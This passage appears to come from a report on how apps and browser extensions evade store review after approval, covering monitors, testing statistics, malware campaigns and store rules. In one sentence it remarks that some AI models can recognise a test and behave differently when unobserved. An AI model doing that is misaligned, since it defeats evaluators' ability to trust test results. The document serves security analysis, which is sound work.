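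Java and Linux both check code on the machine that will run it, when the code arrives. An app store could handle some of the code that is missing at review the same way, because each new piece would be checked before it ran. Conservative checks can also work when data is missing, if the program does very little with that data. For example, a checker might prove that the parking app does nothing with the server's reply except display it, whatever the reply contains, but it couldn't prove that the tariffs were correct.

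The main difficulty is deciding what to prove. "Never reads memory outside its own area" has an exact meaning, but nobody has defined "does what its description in the store promises" as exactly. A program can pass the Java or Linux checks and still send a driver's movements to a data broker. A store that accepted only apps whose future behaviour it could prove harmless would have to reject almost every app that runs downloaded scripts, including those whose developers use them only to fix crashes.

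### Watching the program as it runs

An execution monitor is a mechanism outside a program that checks each action and can block it. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do, so it can handle code that nobody has reviewed. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce using only what the program has done so far and what it is about to do. Firewalls and most operating system protections are monitors of this kind, and an iPhone's permission checks would be too.

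According to Schneider, a rule must meet three conditions:

- It must judge each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can put this right.
- Every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each of them forbids some bad event.

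A monitor can, for example, enforce a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file yet. If it has, the monitor stops the program as soon as it tries to send anything, whether the instruction to send came from the original package or from a script that arrived this morning. The rule is crude, since it also blocks harmless messages, and Schneider warns that it works only if its designer has identified every way the program could read a file or send a message. Some of these may be hard to find.

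A monitor cannot guarantee that a customer who has paid for a service will receive it. The seller's program might still deliver however long the customer has waited, so it never definitely breaks the rule. The monitor could block every other action until the program delivers, but the program could then do nothing. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect a violation but not prevent it, because the monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider shows that measuring the deadline in program steps instead of seconds can solve this problem, since a monitor can halt a program before it takes another step.

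Information leaks cause a different problem, because a single run may not reveal them. Suppose an app requests one of two adverts, depending on whether the user's address book contains a certain name. Whoever supplies the adverts learns whether the name is there, but a monitor watching that run would record only an ordinary request for an advert. Detecting the leak would require comparing that request with the one the app would have made if the address book had been different. The monitor could block all requests after the app has read the address book, but this would block harmless ones too.

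Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring, static analysis and program rewriting, in which a tool alters a program before it runs so that it cannot break the rule. The examples below come from their paper. "Cannot enforce" means the method can't stop every violation without interfering with some programs that obey the rule.

| Method | When it acts | A rule it can enforce | A rule it cannot enforce |
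|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Before the program runs | The program finishes within 100 steps | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer |
| Execution monitor | While the program runs | The program never writes to that part of the disk | The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist |
| Program rewriting | Before the program runs, by changing it | The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | The program finishes on at least one possible input |

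Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable rules. A monitor can enforce all of these too, by running the same analysis when the program loads, and it can also enforce some undecidable rules. For example, no analysis can determine for every program whether it will ever write to the start-up part of the disk, but a monitor can block the write when a program attempts it.

Rewriting can sometimes go further. A rewriting tool can hide the secret file by changing the program so that the file never appears when the program lists a folder's contents. This prevents the program from reacting to the file if it would have done so, and otherwise leaves its behaviour unchanged. The tool therefore works without any need to determine which kind of program it is changing.

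The paper also shows that Schneider's conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a service lends an item to one program at a time and can't take it back. When the first program signals that it has finished, the service lends the item to a second. If the first program then uses the item again, a monitor can detect the violation, but both programs already have the item. Similarly, if a monitor detects the parking app misusing a location after sending it to the developer's server, the monitor can't retrieve the location from that server. If the misuse takes place entirely on the server, a monitor on the phone won't detect it.

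Monitors also have practical drawbacks. They usually slow a program down, and they may stop it halfway through a job, leaving someone to undo the part already done. Static analysis finds a problem before the program runs, so it is often worth using both, even for rules that a monitor could enforce alone.

### What clean tests can establish

All these methods need a precise rule. Reviewers often don't have one, so they try the app and see whether anything goes wrong. If nothing does, we can calculate how often it might still fail, provided the tests are independent of one another and resemble ordinary use.

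Suppose the app fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

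| Tests, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

(For ten tests, *p* is too large for the approximation, so the table uses the exact formula.)

An app that passes 3,000 tests could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million tasks. That is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. One failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A reviewer who opens the app only ten times can conclude even less. At one minute per test, lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take a tester nearly six years of non-stop work.

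The calculation gives a misleading result if the tests leave out whatever triggers the failure. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain a trigger that always makes the app fail, which means 10,000 failures in a million tasks. If the tester picks 3,000 tasks at random from real use, the app will fail about 30 of them, and the tester will notice the problem. But if the tester's own tasks never contain the trigger, the app will pass all 3,000 tests, and the formula will give an upper limit of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind will only lower the limit further, and after three million it will be 10,000 times too low.

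Collect Cards' location check was a trigger of this kind. The app would have passed any number of tests near Apple's headquarters, but those tests would have shown only how it behaved in that part of California. A program that can recognise a test, as some AI models can, has an even more reliable trigger, because it can behave differently whenever it is not being tested.

The tests must also be independent. If a tester opens an app 3,000 times in one afternoon while the developer's server keeps the same setting, the tester has tested the app 3,000 times under that setting but has observed the server's choice of setting only once.

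Random sampling can also miss a rare trigger, even when it works as intended. If a trigger occurs in one task in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 tasks will miss it about 97% of the time. The upper limit of 0.1% is still correct, because the trigger causes only ten failures in a million tasks. But the formula gives every failure equal weight. If the developer can choose who encounters the trigger, all ten may happen to the people the developer wanted to harm.

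Some triggers are easier to test for than others. Cohen described a virus that did no damage until a certain date and then made the computer unusable. A tester who suspects a date trigger can check for it by setting the computer's clock forward. The tester has no similar way to set off behaviour that depends on a decision the developer will make after approval, as Epic's payment option did.

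## How common is evasion in real stores?

Nobody knows what share of approved software later does something its reviewers never saw. Researchers have found tens of thousands of suspected cases, but each count includes only those the study's method could detect.

The counts also measure different things. Evasion here means getting a program approved and then having it do something the store would have rejected it for. Some studies count only evasion, while others count every malicious program they find in a store, including those that reviewers approved because they missed harmful code already in the package.

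### Browser extensions

Browser extensions are small programs that add features such as ad blocking to a web browser. The largest store for them, Google's Chrome Web Store, had nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025. Extensions update automatically unless they need new permissions, so a developer's changes soon reach everyone who has installed the extension. Researchers can study these changes because archives keep old versions, including those of many extensions that Google has removed.

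Google removed an extension called "AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI" in January 2026 for stealing users' conversations with chatbots. According to Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates*, updates resumed in July with a version that dropped the offending code and included an admission of the earlier wrongdoing. Two weeks later, another update added code that opens an affiliate link, which earns someone a commission, every time the extension updates.

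*Time Is of the Essence* (Olsson, 2026) describes a campaign of 146 extensions that made money from updates. The operators published frequent, almost empty updates because each one gave the extension an occasion to send users to sites the operators controlled, including networks that spread malicious adverts. A reviewer comparing two versions would have found hardly any difference. The operators also used different code, web domains and developer accounts, so the extensions looked unrelated. Olsson found them by grouping extensions that had updated in similar patterns between 2022 and 2025. Nobody had previously reported 65 of the 146 extensions (45%). The method would probably miss a lone extension, or a campaign whose operators staggered their updates.

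Microsoft runs a separate store for its Edge browser, which can run almost all the same extensions as Chrome. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) identified 79 extensions that had appeared in both stores and that Google had removed as malware. Microsoft had also removed 43 of them. By comparing code, the researchers found 11 malicious extensions that were still available on Edge when the study period ended in March 2025. These had stayed there for an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome counterparts.

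Microsoft's store still offered at least 14% of a known set of malicious extensions. Few results in this field have such a clear denominator. But the set includes only extensions that Google had already caught and whose names and descriptions in the two stores were similar enough to match. Malicious extensions change their names more often than others do, so the comparison probably missed some.

Chaudhry and colleagues also show why counting Google's removals is a poor way to count malware. Of 216,299 extensions removed from the Chrome store, 72% had no published reason, and some of those may have been withdrawn by their own developers. Google gave malware as the reason for only 3%. These labels can also change. One extension, which had already been removed and reinstated several times, disappeared without explanation in July 2024. Google labelled it malware in March 2025, although its code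 had not changed in the meantime.

Some developers wait years before turning an extension against its users. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports on five extensions that had worked normally since 2018. In mid-2024 an update made them download new JavaScript every hour and run it, whatever it contained. They then recorded the websites their users visited. These five had about 300,000 users. The 4.3 million in the title covers the entire campaign, which involved 20 Chrome and 125 Edge extensions according to Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions*. A study that followed the five for their first five years would have classed them all as harmless.

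An extension can also change owners. LayerX, a security company, investigated several Chrome extensions that became malicious immediately after such a change. The extensions began to fetch settings from a server, which let the new owners rewrite the web pages users visited without submitting another update to the store. Google could no longer infer much about who controlled the extensions from what it had learned about the original developers.

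The studies described so far began with a known case or a suspicious pattern. In *It's not Easy*, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025) tried to search the store more generally. They trained three classifiers, programs that learn from examples how to sort things into groups. They used 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 assumed to be harmless because they had stayed in the store. On examples held back for testing, the classifiers were about 98% accurate. When all three agreed that an extension was malicious, they were wrong less than 2% of the time.

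The researchers then ran the classifiers on 35,462 extensions that developers had published or updated in 2023. All three classifiers flagged the same 1,131 extensions. Google had already removed 28 of these as malware before the manual check began. The researchers examined 200 of the others by hand, spending from a few minutes to several hours on each, and confirmed that 40 were malicious. Another 12 looked suspicious, but they could not be sure. The system had seemed almost perfect in the laboratory, but it was wrong about most of the extensions they checked. They attribute this to changes in extensions over time, which make old examples a poor guide to new ones.

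The total of 68 is therefore a minimum. We can't apply the 20% found by hand to all the flagged extensions, because the researchers chose the 200 from groups with similar code instead of at random. They also didn't search for malware among the 34,331 extensions that at least one of the three classifiers had not flagged. Antivirus products would not have found the rest. When the team sent the 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, only 173 were flagged by more than one product.

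An older study comes closer to measuring evasion itself, because it compared successive versions of the same extension. For *You've Changed* (2020), Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 Chrome extensions over six years. They looked for extensions whose ratings had suddenly fallen, as might happen when users notice a bad update, and confirmed 45 as malicious. They then found 143 more by searching for updates that had added similar code to other extensions. Of these, 64 were still online, with almost 2.5 million users. But the first step worked only for extensions with at least 50 ratings and comments, and just 2,256 had that many. It also relied on users noticing that something was wrong.

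### Mini-programs inside WeChat

WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with over a billion users, lets people open small programs inside it without installing them separately. WeChat reviews these mini-programs before release and gives users a form for reporting suspicious ones afterwards. Among more than four million mini-programs, *Real or Rogue* (2026) found 3,587 malicious ones that displayed a fake version of this form. The fake form discards complaints or sends them elsewhere, so WeChat never receives them. Any count based on user reports will therefore miss these programs.

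Yang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Understanding Miniapp Malware*, instead studied mini-programs that had disappeared from the WeChat store. They had collected 4,595,680 mini-programs by June 2022, and 360,467 of these were gone by the end of that year. They searched the missing ones for two signs of evasion: code that could run text as new instructions, and a server-controlled setting that could replace the normal screen with an outside web page. They found one or both in 19,905. One mini-program listed the calories in foods during review. Its developer could later change a value on the server to show a game with purchases, without providing the business documents that WeChat requires for games.

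The researchers checked 500 of the 19,905 mini-programs by hand and found they had identified the code correctly in 487. Most of the errors came from a function called "evaluate", which in some shopping programs let customers review what they had bought. The check confirms that the mini-programs could have evaded review, but not that they all did. In 451 of the 500, the code included a file that developers commonly use to bundle other people's software, so some developers may not have known what it could do.

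Yang's team treated removal from the store as confirmation that a mini-program was malicious. Developers also withdraw mini-programs for ordinary reasons, so the total may include some benign ones. It also leaves out the 4.2 million mini-programs that were still in the store, which would include any that had successfully evaded detection.

### Phone apps

For Android, most of the recent evidence comes from security companies investigating particular campaigns. In April 2026 one of them, Zscaler, found a file reader in Google's store that delivered Anatsa, malware that targets users of banking apps. Cyber Security News reports that people had downloaded the file reader more than 10,000 times before Google removed it. Zscaler explained after an earlier wave in 2025 that Anatsa's operators submit an app that seems harmless, and after installation the app downloads the malware disguised as an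 update. The company also reported 77 other malicious apps in Google's store with over 19 million installations. These belonged to several malware families, so we can't assume that all 77 changed after approval.

According to Heise's *Clever advertising scam with Android apps busted after all*, Google removed 224 apps involved in SlopAds, a 2025 advertising fraud, after people had installed them 38 million times. The apps had no malicious function when submitted, but after installation they fetched encrypted settings containing the location of the fraud code. HUMAN Security, which uncovered the scheme, found that this code loaded only if the user had arrived through one of the operators' own adverts. A researcher who found the same app by searching the store would have seen no fraud, even after months of testing.

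In the Vapor campaign, later updates added the malicious functions, including intrusive adverts and attempts to steal passwords, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Large-scale ad fraud campaign steals user credentials and credit card data*. SecurityWeek reports that most of the apps the security company Bitdefender identified first appeared between August 2024 and January 2025. New ones were still arriving in March 2025, and 15 were available when the investigation ended a week later.

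*Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026) compared Apple's store with unofficial Iranian ones and incidentally found three disguised Iranian apps that appeared in both. One looked like a video-sharing app outside Iran but became a well-known classified advertising service when opened from an Iranian internet address. Another changed from a web browser into a book reader, and the third from a copy of Google Maps into an Iranian navigation app. The companies behind them seem to have wanted to stay in Apple's store despite sanctions, so evasion does not always mean that an app will harm its users.

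*Beyond App Markets* (2024) studied apps promoted through the messaging service Telegram. It found 12 apps in Apple's store whose names and descriptions concealed their real purpose, such as pornography. All 12 were gone from the store by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

The table lists the main counts, newest first. We can't add them together, because they cover different stores and periods and use different definitions.

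| Study | What it searched | How it found cases | Count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson, 2026 | Chrome extensions, 2022–2025 | Similar update times | 146 in one campaign | Extensions that update independently |
| *Real or Rogue*, 2026 | Over 4 million WeChat mini-programs | Imitation reporting forms | 3,587 | Malicious programs without such a form |
| *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit*, 2026 | Apps in both Iranian stores and Apple's | Manual inspection | 3 | Disguised apps from anywhere else |
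| Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026 | 79 extensions in both the Chrome and Edge stores | Comparing code with known malware | 11 still on Edge | Malware that Google had not caught |
| Heise, 2025 | Android apps in one advertising fraud | A security company's investigation | 224 | Other operators |
| Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2025 | 35,462 Chrome extensions | Classifiers, then Google's removals and checks by hand | 68 | Most flagged extensions and all the others |
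| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 360,467 mini-programs that had left WeChat | Code that could evade review | 19,905 | Everything still in the store |
| *Beyond App Markets*, 2024 | iPhone apps promoted on Telegram | Matching them with Apple's store | 12 | Apps promoted elsewhere |
| Pantelaios and colleagues, 2020 | 922,684 versions of Chrome extensions | Falling ratings, then similar updates | 143, plus the first 45 | Updates unlike those of the first 45 |

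### The stores' own figures

Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, about a third of them (nearly 59,000) for changing after approval. Those 59,000 equal about 2.7% of the 2.17 million apps in its store, but that percentage is an unreliable estimate of how many apps evade review. Apple may have approved many of the removed apps in earlier years, and the figure leaves out any that it has not caught.

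The share of evasive apps that review catches before release can't be calculated by comparing the removals with the 22,000 or so submissions that Apple rejected for hidden or undocumented features. Those rejections make up 27% of the combined total of about 81,000, but Apple counts rejections by submission and removals by app, so a developer who tries three times can add three to the total. Some undocumented features are also harmless, and reviewers may have another reason, such as copying a competitor, for rejecting an app that was going to change later.

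Figures for developer accounts are even harder to interpret. Apple (2025) reported closing more than 146,000 accounts over fraud concerns in 2024, and the number rose to about 193,000 in 2025. Apple does not report how many of these developers had changed an app after approval. The amount of software removed can also vary widely from one account to another. In the Chrome data collected by Rosenzweig and colleagues, developers who had published malware had a median of 18 extensions but an average of 338, because a few had published far more than the rest.

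Some account closures may be mistakes. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's app review, said he had spoken to several developers whom Apple had wrongly accused of fraud, according to mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs*. Apple received 10,127 appeals against account closures in 2025 and restored 499 accounts, or about 5%. That figure is not a reliable measure of how often Apple was wrong, because Apple decides the appeals itself and most developers did not appeal.

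Google reported that in 2025 it blocked more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from being published in its store and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. It says it continues to check apps after publishing them, but it does not report how many changed after approval or how many it rejected over hidden features.

Google's totals have fallen. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives 2.36 million blocked apps and 158,000 banned accounts for 2024, and 2.28 million and 333,000 for 2023. It suggests that fewer malicious apps are reaching review. That may be right, but the number of apps a store catches depends both on how many people try and on how good the store is at catching them:

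apps caught = bad apps submitted × share detected

The number of apps Google blocked fell by about 26% between 2024 and 2025. This could happen if bad submissions fell by 26% and Google detected the same share of them, or if bad submissions stayed the same and the share detected fell from, for example, 90% to 67%. The published totals don't show which is closer to the truth. Similarly, the number of accounts Apple closed could have risen because there were more bad accounts or because Apple detected a larger share of them.

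### Why these counts do not give a rate

To calculate a rate of evasion, we would need to know how many programs evaded review and how many could have. We don't know the first number because successful evasion leaves no record at the store. Confirmed cases give a lower bound if investigators classified them correctly, but the data don't show how much higher the true number is.

The cases investigators find are also unlikely to be typical. A fraud that affects millions of people attracts more attention than an app that spies on twenty chosen victims. Researchers can link a careless operator's products through reused code or web domains, but a careful operator's products may never appear in a dataset. If the better-hidden programs differ systematically from the others, collecting more cases by the same methods won't correct the bias.

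A count of every app that can change after approval would include many honest ones, such as the Android apps that loaded extra game levels and the iPhone apps that used JSPatch to fix crashes. It would not give a reliable upper limit either, because an app can also evade review through a dormant feature or a planted flaw, neither of which requires a tool for loading code.

### What kind of study would give a rate

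Measuring evasion means measuring two rates, the chance that reviewers will approve an app designed to evade them and the share of approved apps that later do something the store would have rejected.

Researchers can measure how often review approves evasive apps by submitting test apps of their own. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) reports that Apple approved a test app that could secretly monitor activity on an iPhone. The app did not collect, transmit or store any user data, and the researchers never released it. But this was a single submission, and it could have been approved even if Apple rejects 95% of such apps. Researchers whose test apps were rejected may also be less likely to publish the result.

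A proper test would need many harmless apps that used different kinds of evasion, reviewers who did not know which submissions were tests, and ideally the store's permission. If the reviewers approved 60 of 200 test apps, the estimated chance of approval would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. The estimate would apply only to the evasion methods tested, and real attackers may have better ones.

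Measuring the second rate requires a random sample of all approved apps, suspicious or not. Suppose researchers pick 2,000 apps approved in one month and follow each for two years, keeping every version and recording what it downloads. If 10 evaded review, the rate over that period is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.9%. The researchers would have to define evasion in advance so that they didn't count ordinary bug fixes.

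Detection software could reduce the work, but the researchers would still need to examine some apps it had not flagged. Suppose a random sample of the 1,131 extensions that Rosenzweig and colleagues flagged had shown that 20% were malicious, or about 226 in all. Suppose they had also checked a random 300 of the other 34,331 and found nothing wrong. As the calculation for clean tests showed, up to 1% of those others could still be malicious, or another 343. The overall rate could then be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.6%, with most of the uncertainty coming from the unflagged extensions. Checking 3,000 of them instead of 300, and again finding nothing, would reduce the 343 to about 34. At two hours each, those 3,000 checks would take one person around three years.

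A method that takes less work comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one detector finds 100 evasive apps and another finds 80, with 40 on both lists. The first detector found half of the apps on the second's list, so it may have found about half of all evasive apps. That gives an estimated total of 200, of which 60 are on neither list. But this works only if the detectors are independent. Two detectors that installed apps directly from Google's store would both have missed the SlopAds fraud, and the estimate would be too low.

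The same problem can spoil a random sample if the researchers test every app in only one way. They would need to open each app from several countries, on both real and simulated phones, and after arriving through both adverts and searches. They would also need to keep watching for long enough, since the five ShadyPanda extensions behaved normally for about six years. The stores are best placed to do this because they hold a complete list of approved apps and every version that developers have submitted. Neither Apple's nor Google's figures for 2025 include the results of re-examining a random sample.

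## What did the stores change, and did it work?

Apple and Google have responded by banning certain kinds of software, limiting what a device will run, continuing to check apps after release, and punishing developers who deceive them. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often developers evade review, so nobody can say exactly how much any countermeasure has reduced evasion. We can more easily work out which of the five routes a countermeasure closes, then look for later cases in which developers used the others.

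### Apple's rule on downloaded code

Apple's early licence for iPhone developers let apps use scripts only if one of Apple's own engines ran them. In September 2010 Apple let developers include other engines, as long as their apps downloaded no code. It also published its review guidelines for the first time. Rule 2.7 read: "Apps that download code in any way or form will be rejected."

*Fixing Section 2.5.2*, an essay by the makers of the iPhone app iSH, explains why review depends on such a rule. Apple mostly reviews each version once, so its approval means little if the app can then replace its own instructions. The rule matters mainly for scripts, since the iPhone already blocks downloaded machine code.

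Web pages were an exception from the start. In January 2013, a contributor to *appstore ios apps and interpreted code where do they draw the line*, a thread on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, noted that apps could download web code because Apple's built-in WebKit engine ran it. An app that did little more than display a website could therefore change completely without breaking the rule.

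By 2017 the rule was numbered 2.5.2, and Apple cited it that March in its complaint to developers who used hot patching. In June, Apple added an exception. iClarified's *Apple Updates Its App Store Review Guidelines, Here's All the Changes* (2017) prints the old and new versions side by side. Both forbid apps to download, install or execute code, but the new one lets apps for teaching, developing or testing code download code if users can see and edit all of it.

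The current version, in Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, bans only code "which introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". It also limits the exception to educational apps. A developer can now argue that a script that fixes a crash doesn't change the app's features, but nobody could argue that about the streaming service in Collect Cards.

Apple has also applied the rule to code that the user chose to run. iSH gives people a command line for installing and running programs. According to its makers, Apple once rejected it for installing or launching executable code during review, although the reviewer had told it to. After they removed the tool for installing programs, a reviewer used another command to download it again, then rejected iSH for having it. The makers compare this to rejecting a drawing app because of what the reviewer drew.

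They suggest that Apple should distinguish between code the developer sends and code the user supplies. This fits the purpose of review better, because an app that runs its user's scripts is still the app Apple inspected. A dishonest developer could exploit the distinction by persuading users to paste in a harmful script, but that is harder than sending one silently. The distinction is less clear when an AI model writes the code at the user's request, as in Replit and Vibecode, two apps Apple has enforced rule 2.5.2 against.

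### Mini apps and hidden features

In June 2017, Apple introduced Rule 4.7, which lets an app offer small programs by other developers. At first it covered software such as games written for web browsers. These programs had to run on Apple's engines and could use only the functions available to an ordinary web page. The host app's developer had to give Apple a list of the programs on request.

Apple later extended the rule to let emulators of old games consoles offer games to download, according to a later entry in cur.at's series on guideline changes, which includes *Changes after WWDC 2018* (2018). The rule now also covers mini apps, chatbots and plug-ins. Apple revised its rules on such external software again in November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*).

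Under Apple's rule 4.7, the host app's developer is responsible for everything the host offers. Apple can reject the host if a mini app breaks the guidelines, but the developer does most of the checking. WeChat's trouble with its own mini-programs shows how hard that checking is. The rule therefore passes Apple's problem on to the developer, who also approves software that can change afterwards.

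Apple's rule 2.3.1 addresses server-side switches by banning hidden, dormant and undocumented features. Developers must describe every new feature specifically in their notes to the reviewers, make it accessible for review, and keep their servers running during the review. Meta's package with two versions of an app could comply with rule 2.3.1, but Epic's concealed payment option broke it.

In June 2018 Apple also began requiring developers to describe significant new features in their update notes. According to cur.at, several large social networks had been publishing the same generic note with every release, then turning on features remotely for selected users. The new requirement made such features easier to notice, but only if developers described them honestly.

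It is hard to tell how much these bans have achieved, because no later count of apps with JSPatch used the same method as FireEye's 2016 count. Apple's warnings probably deterred many honest developers, who had a business to lose. But they did not deter the developers of Collect Cards, and according to Wu and colleagues, commercial hot-patching tools remained widely used.

### Google's rules for Android and Chrome

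Google introduced its rule in April 2013, the same month Facebook was installing test versions of its app directly on Android phones. An app from Google's store could no longer modify, replace or update its own package except through the store. The rule's literal wording still allowed an app to load a separate file alongside its unchanged package.

The current policy closes that gap by forbidding apps to download executable code, such as Java files or native libraries, from anywhere except Google Play. It exempts code that runs in an interpreter or virtual machine with only indirect access to Android's functions, such as JavaScript in a web page. Scripts that an app loads at runtime must not allow violations of Google's other policies. Google separately bans hidden features and attempts to evade review.

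An honest developer can therefore send a React Native app a script that fixes a crash. Google has less reason than Apple to argue about whether the script changes a feature, but it must still find out what the script does. Google's ban on downloaded programs clearly covers the fake update that installs the banking malware Anatsa. The ban gave Google grounds to remove the file-reader app that Anatsa's operators used, but it did not stop them from getting the app into the store in 2026.

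Google is stricter with Chrome extensions. Each extension contains a manifest, a file that lists its permissions and the version of Google's extension system it was written for. Extensions written for Manifest V3, which Google's store began accepting in 2021, must include all their code in the package. Developers can't get round this by including an interpreter and sending it commands as data. Google makes exceptions for debugging and for tools that run scripts supplied by the user, which is close to what iSH's makers wanted from Apple. By mid-2025 Google had switched off extensions in the older format for ordinary users.

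| What arrives after approval | May an iPhone app use it? | May an Android app use it? | May a Chrome extension use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiled program | No, and the phone refuses to run it | Only if it comes from Google Play | No |
| A script from the developer | Only if it doesn't add or change features | Only if it can't lead to breaches of other policies | No |
| A web page | Yes, if its content follows the guidelines | Yes, if its content follows the policies | Yes, but without the extension's special powers |
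| A setting that turns on a feature in the package | Yes, if Apple knows about the feature | Yes, if the feature isn't hidden | Yes, if the package shows what the feature does |

Chrome's rule should make review more useful, because the reviewer has all the code. But the extensions that LayerX investigated needed only settings from a server to rewrite web pages, and the extension whose developer admitted earlier wrongdoing received its affiliate link in an ordinary update. The ShadyPanda extensions were downloading new JavaScript every hour in 2024, while Google was still phasing out the older format. Researchers could test whether the change worked by comparing how often extensions in each format became malicious, allowing for differences in age and popularity.

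None of these bans would have helped a reviewer spot the news reader that Wang's team built. It downloaded data, ran only approved instructions and had no hidden feature in the usual sense. Apple could have banned deliberate flaws, but reviewers would still have had to find the flaw and show that it was deliberate.

### What the device refuses to run

A limit built into a phone applies each time a program runs, whether or not a reviewer noticed a problem. The iPhone runs only signed machine code, which prevents apps from running machine code that they download or, outside the browser, generate on the device. Apps can still change their behaviour through scripts, server-side switches and new paths through approved code.

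The known cases suggest that this limit works. Wang's team planted a flaw and rearranged signed instructions because they could not download new ones. Collect Cards used scripts instead, and Epic used a switch. Miller got round the limit only through a fault that Apple then fixed. These cases do not show that the limit reduced total evasion, since developers may have moved to other routes.

Android's limits came later and are weaker. Since version 10, released in 2019, an app can't directly run a program file saved in its own writable folder. This blocks one way of running a downloaded program, but an app can still load Java code or a native library from the same folder.

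Android 14, released in 2023, requires an app to make a downloaded Java code file read-only before loading it. Poeplau and colleagues had warned in 2014 that an attacker could replace downloaded code if an app stored it where another program could write. Making the file read-only makes it harder for an attacker to alter the code after it is downloaded and before it runs.

The requirement does not protect against an attacker who replaces the file on its way to the phone, as the researchers did with the game's advertising library. The app would mark the attacker's file as read-only and run it. The requirement also does not stop a dishonest developer, whose app can download a harmful file, mark it as read-only and load it.

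Poeplau's team also found a weakness that did not depend on apps downloading code. One Android app could load code from another installed app, and with certain settings the system did not check who had made the second app. An attacker could therefore install an app under the name that the first one expected. This weakness and the attack on downloaded code together put more than 30,000 apps at risk. Making downloaded files read-only does not fix this weakness, because the code is already in an installed package.

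Both Android limits apply only to apps declared as built for the relevant version or a later one. Google requires new apps and updates in its store to target a recent version, so their developers can't avoid the limits by declaring an old one. Developers who distribute apps elsewhere have more freedom to do so.

Google's limits protect the downloaded file from tampering. Unlike the scheme Poeplau's team proposed, they don't require anyone to have inspected it. They make honest apps safer, but the store's approval still doesn't cover the code those apps download.

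### Checking apps after release

Google Play Protect is a scanner built into most Android phones. It checks installed apps wherever they came from, and can warn the user, disable an app or remove it. In 2023 Google added a check that analyses the code of unfamiliar apps when someone tries to install them.

A scanner on the user's phone can examine code that an ordinary laboratory test would miss, such as the SlopAds fraud code, which was on the victims' phones. But a scanner that looks for harmful code may find nothing when an app changes its behaviour through a setting or a web page. People had also installed the SlopAds apps millions of times before Google removed them.

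Google reported that in 2024 Play Protect scanned more than 200 billion apps a day and identified over 13 million new malicious apps. The daily figure includes repeated scans of the same apps. The malicious app count covers only apps from outside Google Play, so it does not show how well the scanner catches apps that Google has already approved.

Google can also delete an app from people's phones remotely. In June 2010 it deleted two apps that the security researcher Jon Oberheide had built as an experiment. They misrepresented their purpose and could fetch new code from his server. Deleting an app from phones does more than removing it from a store. After Apple removed *Fortnite* from its store, the game's payment option still worked on iPhones that already had the game.

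Apple's total of apps removed for changing after approval is the clearest evidence that later checks find problems. But Apple does not report how long those apps had been available, how many people had used them, or whether its own tools or outside complaints had exposed them. The total therefore cannot be used to judge how quickly Apple removes such apps.

### Punishing developers

Apple warns developers that it will remove their apps and expel them from its developer programme if they try to trick the review process. One developer posted a rejection notice with a similar warning in a forum thread called *Guideline 2.5.2*. For some content violations, Apple first asks the developer to remove the material and submit a plan for complying with the rules, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Serious or repeated violations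 can still lead to immediate expulsion.

Expulsion deters developers who have a valuable account and would struggle to get another, but it does less to deter those who can open a new one. Collect Cards, for example, returned under different accounts. Google is trying to make such returns harder through Android developer verification. Under a plan it announced in August 2025, people with certified Android phones could install an app in the normal way only if a developer with a verified identity had registered it. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand worldwide from 2027.

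The identity checks are meant to stop banned developers from returning under another name. They close none of the five routes, because a verified developer's app can still download code or turn on a hidden feature. In support of the plan, Google said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in apps from its own store. That may justify more scrutiny of those apps, but it does not show that identity checks will reduce the malware. Apple has long checked identities and still closes many accounts over fraud concerns, though it might have to close more without the checks.

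Verification also affects honest developers. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, said the requirement would end its project because it could not make volunteer developers register with Google. In November 2025 Google responded to such criticism by promising a separate installation process for experienced users willing to accept the risk of unverified apps.

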